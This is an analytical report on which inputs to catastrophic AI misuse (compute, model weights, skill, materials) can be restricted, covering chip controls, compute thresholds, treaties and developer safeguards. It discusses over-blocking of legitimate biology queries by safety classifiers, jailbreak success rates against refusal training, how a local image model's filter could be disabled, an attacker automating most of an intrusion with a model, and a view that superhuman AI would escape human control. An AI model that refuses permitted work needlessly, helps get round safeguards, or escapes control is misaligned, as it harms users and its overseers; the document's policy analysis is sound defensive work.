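# The inputs to catastrophic AI misuse, and which of them can be restricted

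## What a dangerous project needs, and what it takes to restrict an input

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means people deliberately using it to cause harm on a mass scale. Researchers worry mostly about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Governments and companies already try to make such projects harder. The United States limits exports of advanced chips, AI developers filter what their models will answer, and some makers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. These measures all withhold an input, meaning anything a project must have to succeed, such as chips, a model, materials or skill. Whether withholding an input helps depends on how badly the attacker needs it and whether anyone can refuse to supply it, two questions that people easily confuse.

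*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents, incompetence, and AI systems that act against their operators. In misuse, the harmful aim comes from the user, and the system may do exactly what the user wants. The word "catastrophic" narrows the scope further. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets aside cases such as someone using ChatGPT to help with a bomb attack, which deserve attention but involve a different scale of harm.

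What a person can do with AI's help depends on more than the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes this as a function:

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

Here $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the user could do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the AI's ability, and $X$ is the assisted user's outside access, for instance to tools. Nobody has calibrated the function, and it allows for the possibility that the AI's help makes no difference. It is useful for showing why researchers measure uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the means they already had. The same model may give a novice a lot of uplift and an expert almost none. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, similarly tie the likelihood of malicious use to the actor's skills, resources and intentions as well as to the model,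 and add that outsiders have trouble finding out these things about the actor.

### Building a model and using one

A project that builds a dangerous model itself needs very different inputs from one that uses a model somebody else has finished.

A builder needs computing power ("compute"), training data, and algorithms, which are the techniques that turn compute and data into a capable system. Compute comes from AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, which are made for training and running large models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats these three as the key inputs to modern AI, and Anderljung and Hazell add talent. A builder also needs money, which buys most of the other inputs.

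Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and whoever has the weights can run the model. Running a trained model, called inference, takes far fewer resources than training it, because someone else has already supplied the compute, data and engineering for training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so they need no AI chips of their own, but they have to get past any safeguards the developer has added.

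| Input | Building a dangerous model | Using a finished one |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and compute | A great deal, for training | Little for a small model; none of one's own for a closed model |
| Data | A large training set | None, unless the project adapts the model |
| Algorithms | Know-how in training models | Already embodied in the model |
| Model | The thing the project is trying to make | Weights, or an account with the developer |
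| Skill | AI research and engineering | Skill in the attack itself, some of which the model may supply |
| Money | Chips, electricity and salaries | Mostly the cost of the attack |
| Physical materials | None beyond the computing hardware, until the attack | Needed for a biological or chemical attack |

A project can also train open weights a little further for its own purposes, which costs more than using them as they are but much less than training a model from scratch.

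In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) simulated the computing needed for campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (a parameter is one of the numbers in the weights). Ten Nvidia V100s, an older data-centre chip, would exceed the upper estimates for every campaign, and a second-hand set cost a few thousand dollars. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at $10^{25}$ FLOP of training compute, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A rule about large training runs does not restrict somebody running a small finished model at home.

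These campaigns are frauds and propaganda, though, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry them out well. The study is therefore good evidence that running a small model takes little compute, but only weak evidence about mass-casualty attacks. Anderljung and Hazell recount a case closer to such attacks. In 2021, two researchers got a drug-discovery model to propose more than 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It is alarming that this took so little compute, but to harm anyone, someone would still have to make one of the molecules and disperse it, and the laptop doesn't help with either step.

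### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage currently limits a project most. A chokepoint is an input that an authority can withhold from chosen actors. For a novice with a downloaded model, the bottleneck may be laboratory skill, which isn't a chokepoint because no agency can confiscate what a trained biologist knows. Advanced chips are a chokepoint because a government can block their export, but this novice doesn't need them.

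An input is a usable chokepoint only if it meets five conditions. It must be necessary to the project and have no ready substitute. Somebody must be able to see it and to withhold it, and withholding it must leave most legitimate use unaffected.

Whether an input is necessary depends on the project, as the table shows. Training data matters to someone building a model but hardly at all to someone who downloads the finished one. Whether an input has substitutes is harder to judge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of its own model, rates Beam's added contribution to biological-weapons capability as immaterial compared with that of existing open-weight models. If that is right, withholding Beam would barely hinder anyone seeking such weapons. This reasoning is sound for a single model but troubling when every developer uses it, because each release then becomes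 part of the baseline used to justify the next. Inputs can also substitute for one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, so know-how partly replaces chips.

Authorities need to detect a dangerous project early enough to stop it. The forum post on catastrophic misuse argues that they have time to act if the process takes weeks and involves orders for DNA or specialised equipment, but not if a small group can finish quickly with ordinary resources. Authorities can also track an input without knowing how its owner uses it, so *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists monitoring how compute is used as a task in addition to tracking chips.

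Some inputs are visible but can't be recalled. Everyone can see an open-weight model on a download page, but once people have copied it, the developer can no longer monitor its users or cut them off. Algorithms are hard to restrict for a different reason. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its research insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and can leak in a conversation.

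The condition about legitimate use is the one that Anderljung and Hazell work out most fully. They call the problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, since nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. With their terms slightly reworded, the quantity to estimate is:

$$\frac{\text{misuses}}{\text{uses}} \times \frac{\text{harm per misuse}}{\text{benefit per use}} \times \frac{\text{share of misuses caught}}{\text{share of uses caught}} \times \frac{\text{effect on each misuse}}{\text{effect on each use}}$$

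The first two fractions make up the paper's value ratio, and the last two make up its targetedness ratio. (One sentence in the paper defines targetedness as the inverse of this, but the equation and the rest of the discussion require the definition used here.) If the overall result is above 1, the restriction prevents harm that outweighs the benefit it destroys.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is a misuse, and a filter blocks 80% of misuses and 2% of legitimate requests. The targetedness ratio is 80% divided by 2%, or 40. Multiplying that by one in 10,000 gives 0.004, so the filter is worth having only if a misuse does more than 250 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. A filter against mildly offensive jokes would fail that test, but one against help with mass killing would pass it easily, even with a much higher rate of false alarms.

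Compute meets this condition poorly when the restriction is aimed at users of small models. Puri also measured ordinary workloads, including protein-structure prediction and call transcription, and all of them needed more compute than the harmful campaigns. Any limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also restrict this ordinary work.

### How the inputs combine

If a project needs several inputs, its chance of success is roughly the chances of getting each one, multiplied together. The illustration that follows uses made-up numbers and assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another.

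Take a person who sets out to cause mass harm, with a 0.9 chance of having enough compute, 0.5 of getting a capable enough model, 0.1 of having or acquiring the skill, and 0.2 of obtaining the materials:

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.009$$

That is slightly under one in a hundred. Now let AI help raise the skill term to 0.5:

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.045$$

The risk per attempt has gone up fivefold, and the bottleneck has moved from skill to materials. If a government then tightens control over materials, so that the chance of obtaining them falls to 0.02:

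$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.0045$$

This is half the original figure. The control has more than cancelled the uplift, without touching the AI.

The arithmetic also shows how a bottleneck differs from a chokepoint. An attacker gains most by raising the lowest number, because it has the most room to rise. Perfect access to compute would improve the original odds by only a ninth, while perfect skill would improve them tenfold. For a defender the starting level doesn't matter, since cutting compute from 0.9 to 0.09 would lower the odds exactly as much as cutting materials from 0.2 to 0.02. The defender's best target is whichever number a government can actually cut by a factor of ten, which depends on the five conditions.

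The expected number of successes also depends on how many people try. With 20 attempts, each with a 0.009 chance of success, it is 0.18. If easier access to skill raises that chance to 0.045 and also leads more people to try, so that there are 100 attempts, the expected number is 4.5, which is 25 times as many. The materials control reduces this to 0.45, which is still more than the original 0.18, even though each attempt is less likely to succeed than it was at first.

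The weak assumption in this calculation is that the terms are independent. Suppose the one person in ten with the right skill can always get the materials too, because the same career supplies both. Materials are then no extra hurdle, and the original product is 0.045 instead of 0.009. AI could also link the steps. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) identifies the ability to combine knowledge, planning, procurement and physical execution as the distinctive danger of automated research systems. Such a system would raise several of the terms at once, so the example above, which changes only one, would understate its effect.

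Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of multiplication to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models from four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through all the steps, and the damage from a success. The estimates came from experts and from language models playing the part of experts. The AI of the time raised the total risk in seven of the nine models, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise across the set. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, which seems right given where the figures come from. The structure is still useful, particularly because it includes AI's effect on how many people try as well as on how well they do.

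### Who is trying

The chances in the example are for a person working alone with no special training, who has a computer and can download a model. Materials are hard for this person to get, and skill is even harder, especially tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets the goal of keeping weapons capabilities out of the hands of such novices.

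A criminal or terrorist group starts with more money and people, and it may recruit somebody with training. In 1995 members of a religious cult released poison on the Tokyo subway without help from AI, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. A group may also steal model weights that it can't download. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND sorts potential thieves by capability and puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in the same middle class as cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND thought a company could defend its weights against that class, at some cost.

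States, by contrast, have laboratories, scientists and lawful access to nearly any material. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each mount serious intrusions more than 100 times a year, and RAND judged in 2024 that the security needed to stop their highest-priority operations was not yet achievable. If all four probabilities in the example are 0.9, their product is about 0.66, and raising skill to 1 increases it by only a ninth. Laboratory advice from a chatbot is therefore of little help to a state, and DNA screening is not much of an obstacle. But a state may lack enough chips to build a leading model of its own, which is why chip controls apply to named countries, while controls on materials are most useful against individuals and small groups.

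It is unsettled whether AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones. Murray and colleagues' cyber models gave mixed results, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a dispute over the same question among people who study biological and chemical weapons.

### What each type of attack needs

A biological attack needs a pathogen, equipment, and people who can carry out delicate procedures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI systems can now supply much of the relevant information and even some tacit knowledge, but some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as serious obstacles for novices. Uplift trials, which measure how much AI helps people do such work, provide some evidence on how serious those obstacles remain. DNA orders get attention as a chokepoint because they are a visible physical step towards a modified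 pathogen. But a disease that spreads between people multiplies by itself, so an attacker could start with a small amount, and a control that detects only bulk purchases would miss the order.

Chemical agents don't reproduce, so causing mass harm takes a large amount of the agent and therefore of its ingredients, and large purchases are easier to notice. Anderljung and Hazell observe that export controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention already limit access to the chemicals and their precursors more than access to information about toxicity.

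For a cyberattack, the materials term drops out. In the example, that leaves 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.045, before AI adds any skill and 0.225 afterwards, and controls on physical supplies change neither number. AI has also made its most visible progress on the skill term. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer disclosed in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. A developer can close such an attacker's account, but that doesn't stop an attacker who runs a capable open-weight model offline.

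People disagree about whether a cyberattack can be catastrophic in the sense used here. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin ranks cyberattacks and bioweapons as the most worrying near-term threats, but describes the ratings behind this as initial intuition. The forum post on catastrophic misuse doubts that cyberattacks alone would reach that scale, since most would probably only prompt spending on defence, though it allows for extreme cases such as damage to critical infrastructure. Neither offers much evidence. If Martin is right, restricting the model itself matters a lot, because a cyber project has so few other inputs that anyone could withhold.

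## The case for restricting computing power

The fullest argument for restricting any input to AI concerns computing power, or compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper with nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other organisations. They claim that access to compute largely determines who can build the most capable models, known as frontier models, and that governments can track and withhold compute more easily than data, algorithms or the models themselves.

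Developers' spending on compute is part of the evidence that it matters. Over the thirteen years to 2023, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers spending more. They did so because a model's performance at its training task, such as predicting the next word, improves smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law. Scaling laws are much less reliable for predicting particular skills, which sometimes appear suddenly, so a regulator can't use them to determine how much compute produces a model that helps with weapons.

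### Four properties

Sastry and colleagues call compute detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and add that a very concentrated supply chain produces it.

Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, usually in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs an industrial building, permits and a large power supply. But satellite photographs don't show what the chips are doing, and an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if developers learn to spread them over many sites.

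Computing power is excludable, which means that whoever controls it can keep others from using it. Anyone who uses AI chips either has them or rents them from someone who can cut off access. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold because nobody can recall copies once they have spread. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

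Compute is fairly easy to measure. An inspector can count the chips in a cluster and look up their speed, memory and rate of data exchange with other chips. From these figures, the inspector can work out whether the cluster could carry out a training run of a given size.

Sastry and colleagues score compute on each property against the other inputs and against the finished model:

| Input or output | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
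|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

(They also score skilled people, who come out below compute on every property.)

The scores are judgements, not measurements on a numerical scale, and the trained-model row is somewhat doubtful. Its "high" for concentration reflects how few organisations can build a frontier model, not how many people have a copy afterwards. Its "medium" for excludability presumably averages over closed models and published weights, which are very different cases. The comparison with compute still holds, because compute is easier to withhold than even a well-guarded model file.

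A usable chokepoint must also leave most legitimate use alone, and restrictions on compute can do this because they need to cover only a small share of chips. The authors estimate that in 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They want rules to cover only these chips and to exempt consumer hardware. The exemption makes the restriction tolerable, but it also leaves out hardware on which someone might run a small model.

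### Who makes the chips

The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them, and the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think that manufacturers could produce high-end chips without EUV, though far less efficiently.

Chip fabrication is nearly as concentrated. In 2020 TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the market for making advanced chips on contract, and Samsung of South Korea had the rest. The fastest AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it.

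As of 2023, the chip designer Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip that most AI developers use. Most developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which outside China are mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

These shares are several years old, and the one for design is probably the least secure, because Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips. But a new designer still needs someone to fabricate its chips, so more competition in design does little to reduce concentration further up the supply chain. New fabrication capacity takes years and many billions of dollars to build.

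The concentration of the chip supply chain gives a few governments power over it. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States each host a company that others can't easily replace, while most countries host none. Governments without such a company can regulate the data centres on their own soil, but they can't decide who gets chips elsewhere. Even the United States needs partners to restrict the whole chain, and smuggling weakens every government's control over chips that have already left the factory.

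### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for this control. They disagree among themselves about which of the specific measures would be wise.

Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. A government could require chip makers and resellers to record every transfer in an international registry, which auditors could use to look for missing chips. The government could also try to learn what a cluster is doing without reading its owner's data. Traffic patterns can help distinguish serving customers from training a model, because a cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, while one that is training a model mostly reads data stored nearby. A regulator that collected reports from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies, because it would know what they were all doing.

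Allocation means influencing who gets compute and when. Some proposals would subsidise compute for people working on defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. Others would slow the whole field. A quota on chip production would do this crudely and raise prices for everybody. Alternatively, governments could buy most of the newest chips at market price and release them gradually, much as they manage strategic oil reserves. The operator of the reserve would have enormous power over the industry, and the stored chips would lose value as better ones appeared.

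Compute offers some unusual tools for enforcement, which means preventing or punishing violations. Manufacturers could build chips that exchange data at full speed only with a fixed number of approved chips, which would make them hard to combine into a large cluster. A chip could also need a regularly renewed digital licence to keep working, or a large training run could need cryptographic approval from several parties. Nuclear weapons have locks that also require approval from several parties. Sastry and colleagues call these tools highly speculative and note that hackers could use a remote off-switch against its owners.

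Some of the tools are much closer to use than others. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres as technologically ready. It gives its lowest rating, which means no working prototype exists, to location tracking in the chip and to hardware that monitors or restricts its own workload. A government that acted soon would therefore learn much more about where chips are than about what people do with them.

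### Thresholds, identity checks and caps

A training-compute threshold is the number of operations used in training above which a rule applies to a model. Above the EU AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission, test the model and work to reduce its risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. Developers above that threshold must report critical safety incidents, and the largest ones must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York has passed a similar law. These laws impose duties on developers that carry out large training runs, but they don't limit the size of those runs.

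The money involved gives a better sense of whom such thresholds affect. Sastry and colleagues assume an H100 that can perform $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, runs at 30% of that speed in practice, and costs about \$5.60 an hour to rent. For a run of $10^{26}$ operations:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.3 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{11} \text{ chip-seconds} \approx 94 \text{ million chip-hours} \approx \$520 \text{ million}$$

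The paper puts the cost at no less than \$100 million. That minimum is correct, but it was calculated for $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the research group Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. On the paper's assumptions, the actual cost is five times as high. Reaching the EU's threshold would cost about \$52 million on the same basis. These are early-2024 prices, but no plausible fall in them would let a lone attacker afford enough computing to come under either law. The laws instead bind the companies whose models an attacker might use.

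Training-compute thresholds are attractive because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it begins. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. A finished model can also do more if its user uses more compute to let it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the recent criticism and describes an emerging view that thresholds are useful for choosing which models to examine, but aren't a complete regulatory regime on their own.

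A "know your customer" rule would require cloud providers to verify the identity of anyone buying a lot of compute, as banks already must for their customers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require such checks for foreign customers renting enough compute to train a model with $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the checks remain a proposal. They would be fairly cheap to run, because providers bill by the chip-hour and so already know how much each customer uses. A provider could also refuse a large job until the customer produced a safety audit, but providers earn more by accepting jobs, so Sastry and colleagues want regulators to set such conditions. A customer who rents a few chips to run a small model would fall below any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary users.

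A cap goes further and forbids training above some amount of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offers a draft moratorium that borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could lower the limit as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out two broad ways to enforce a cap. Authorities can control who obtains the chips, or require hardware that won't operate as a very large cluster without authorisation.

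### Chips and uranium

The analogy with nuclear materials appears in most of this literature. Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, and chips to centrifuges. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor, and both have peaceful and harmful uses. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in their supply chain depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports won't find them.

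Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take the analogy furthest and apply it to misuse. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium to keep them from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. Most of their scheme involves keeping track of the chips. A seller would need a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Inspectors would visit data centres and check the chips on site against the declared inventory, helped by cameras that reveal tampering. Owners of broken or obsolete chips would have to prove that they had taken them out of service, so that chips reported as unusable didn't reappear on the black market.

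Hendrycks and colleagues would add controls in firmware, the software closest to the hardware. A chip can estimate its position from the time that signals take to reach it from several known points. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country, and the chip could shut itself down if it were in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues think that existing chips could gain such features through an update, because the H100 already has security functions to build on. *Technical Requirements* gives hardware-enabled location tracking its lowest rating, which implies a much less optimistic view. The disagreement is a little smaller than it looks, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect firmware only to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, and rely on inspectors for the rest.

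Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme for controlling chips is stronger than their argument that it would restrain terrorists. They report a correlation of 96.5% between the compute behind a model and its overall performance on standard tests, and infer that export controls on compute substantially limit what rogue actors can do. But that compute is used by the model's maker, and a terrorist group that downloads the model gets the same performance without owning the chips. The inference holds only for a group that must train its own model, which a small group would probably not attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues do seem aware of this gap, since they pair chip controls with better protection of weights and safeguards on public AI services, and regard the spread of published weights as irreversible.

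Sastry and colleagues point out the same flaw in the analogy. Someone with the design of a nuclear weapon still has to get the fissile material, which is the hard part, whereas someone with a model's weights doesn't need the compute that was used to train it. The absence of any nuclear terrorism in nearly eighty years is broadly encouraging, but it may be due in large part to the need for fissile material, and AI has no equivalent barrier once someone has the weights.

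### MIRI's proposals for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, wants the strictest limits on compute. Its researchers think that AI far more capable than humans would probably escape human control and cause extinction. They think preventing its development would also reduce misuse.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around half a million dollars in 2025.

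The limits on cluster size and total operations fit together reasonably well. On the assumptions about chip speed used above, sixteen H100s would take about 24 days to perform $10^{22}$ operations and nearly seven years to perform $10^{24}$. Someone with a hidden cluster just under the size limit could therefore break the monitoring rule within a month but would struggle to break the prohibition. Faster arithmetic could shorten these times several-fold, which would reduce the margin of safety.

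Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they consider it much worse to set the ceiling too high than too low. Two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times the permitted amount of computation, and the treaty would forbid anyone to train comparable models from scratch with that much. Because better algorithms would keep raising what a training run of $10^{24}$ operations could achieve, the treaty would also restrict research into them, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they accept that the political will doesn't exist.

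The treaty aims to preserve access to current AI applications, so an attacker who finds today's open-weight models good enough would still have them. It would protect against the misuse of better models that nobody has trained yet, which could still be a great deal of protection if the dangerous abilities have yet to appear.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, advocate building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development, before governments agree to use it. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a global halt and high if governments continue to regulate lightly. But they also rate it as low if the US government takes over AI development and races ahead, a course they consider unacceptably dangerous for other reasons. They list the limited spread of models as one advantage of that course. By their own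 ratings, preventing models from spreading widely can reduce misuse substantially without a cap on training.

### Models that already exist

These measures do little to stop a person from running a finished model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a large model may take only a few dozen chips, and smaller models need far fewer. They argue that regulators therefore have to act before training. Once a model exists, a regulator is unlikely to find every computer that runs it. A thief may steal the model even if its developer intends to keep it closed. The harm also doesn't depend on how widely the model is used, since one user could get the design of a pathogen from it and share the design with thousands of people. Rules about use would come too late in such cases, so a regulator needs to know about the model while its developer is still assembling the chips.

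The reply is convincing for models that don't exist yet, but much still depends on other controls. A developer could report its training run, pass every identity check and then publish the weights. Any attacker could then get the model, even though the compute rules had worked as intended. Advance notice is useful only if an authority can act on it, by stopping the run, delaying release or making the developer guard the weights. A strict cap avoids this problem by preventing the model from existing, but it also prevents whatever good the model would have done.

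Restricting compute is also harder if the dangerous ability doesn't require a large training run. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed fewer than $10^{23}$ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. To account for this difficulty, the Biden order set a reporting threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Sastry and colleagues concede that if specialised models of this size can cause serious harm, compute rules will either miss them or burden a lot of harmless research.

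Their argument is about the development of frontier models, and they expect small-scale uses of compute to need other policies. Applying it to misuse takes a separate argument. It applies most clearly to an attacker who wants a large model that nobody has released or leaked, and who therefore has to train one. A state is more likely to be in that position than a terrorist group. An attacker who needs to run thousands of copies at once might also depend on chips that a government could trace or withhold, but someone who needs only one copy of a model already on the internet doesn't have to train a model or get that many chips.

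## The case for restricting capable models

Limits on training compute come too late to stop an attacker who can download a good enough model, but restricting access to such models might still work. Few organisations can afford to train the strongest models, and the finished model contains the ability that the attacker lacks. As long as the developer keeps the weights private, users have to send their requests to computers the developer controls, so the developer can refuse or record requests and close accounts.

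Developers themselves now claim that their models have dangerous abilities. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5, released in June 2026, could give a malicious actor biological capabilities that they couldn't find anywhere else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version says that, without its safeguards, the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic based this assessment on expert testing, automated tests and a tabletop exercise, which can't establish whether a novice would succeed at the laboratory work.

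### Where a developer can intervene

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a "Misuse Chain", in which somebody acquires capabilities and uses them, the harm reaches its victims, and society responds. They generally prefer to intervene late in the chain, when more facts are available. A developer who receives a question about breaking into a network often can't tell a criminal from the network's own security staff, whereas the police can see what a criminal did. Restricting capabilities makes more sense when later measures would fail, the potential harm is very large, or the restriction barely affects legitimate users. Chemical weapons meet the first two conditions, since it is hard to protect everyone a poison might reach and punishment comes too late for the victims.

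A developer can train a model to be bad at harmful tasks, limit who may use it, or limit what they may do with it. The developer can also keep logs that help investigators later. Most of this requires what Anderljung and Hazell call structured access, where people use the model through a service and never hold the weights. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter, but anyone running the model themselves could easily disable it.

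The drug-discovery model that generated 40,000 toxic molecules is a useful example for weighing prevented misuse against lost legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such models only through a service that blocks molecules above a toxicity threshold, with an approval process for researchers who need the blocked molecules, for instance to develop countermeasures. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented.

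Suppose one request in 100,000 is a misuse, and the filter catches 90% of misuses and 1% of legitimate requests. Half of the blocked misusers find another model, so catching a misuse prevents only half its harm on average. If blocked researchers have no way to appeal, they lose the full value of their requests:

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{\text{harm per misuse}}{\text{benefit per use}} \times \frac{90\%}{1\%} \times \frac{0.5}{1} = 0.00045 \times \frac{\text{harm per misuse}}{\text{benefit per use}}$$

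The filter is worth having if the average misuse does more than about 2,200 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. If an approval process restores 80% of the value that blocked researchers lose, the last fraction becomes 0.5 divided by 0.2. The break-even point then falls to about 440, a fifth of its earlier value, even though the filter is no more accurate.

The result is just as sensitive to what blocked misusers do next. The researchers who made the toxic molecules had built their model from public data and software. If 99% of blocked misusers could build their own model in the same way, the break-even point would rise to about 22,000, even with the approval process. A mass poisoning would do far more harm than that, but the formula uses the average harm, and few misuses would lead to a mass poisoning.

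### Screening requests

The simplest safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards.) This is a big improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding within eight attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why developers also need to detect repeated attempts. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

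Developers add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic screens for cyber misuse in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and passes on anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the request. On most of Anthropic's products, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests. A legitimate user who is blocked therefore gets a weaker answer instead of none, which improves the trade-off in the same way as the approval process in the example.

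Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifier to block many requests it knows are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. The margin also means that legitimate users have harmless requests blocked, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

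Restricting a capable model can block a lot of legitimate use, as it did in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which it reports cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. If nearly all of those requests were legitimate and the classifier still catches as many misuses, the targetedness ratio has risen almost sevenfold. The first assumption is very likely true, but the second depends on Anthropic's own checks, which found that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

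This improvement mostly helped people with health questions or biology homework. Fable 5 still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists couldn't use it for much of their research. The number of blocked requests doesn't reflect this loss, because a single request from someone developing a drug may be worth more than thousands of homework questions.

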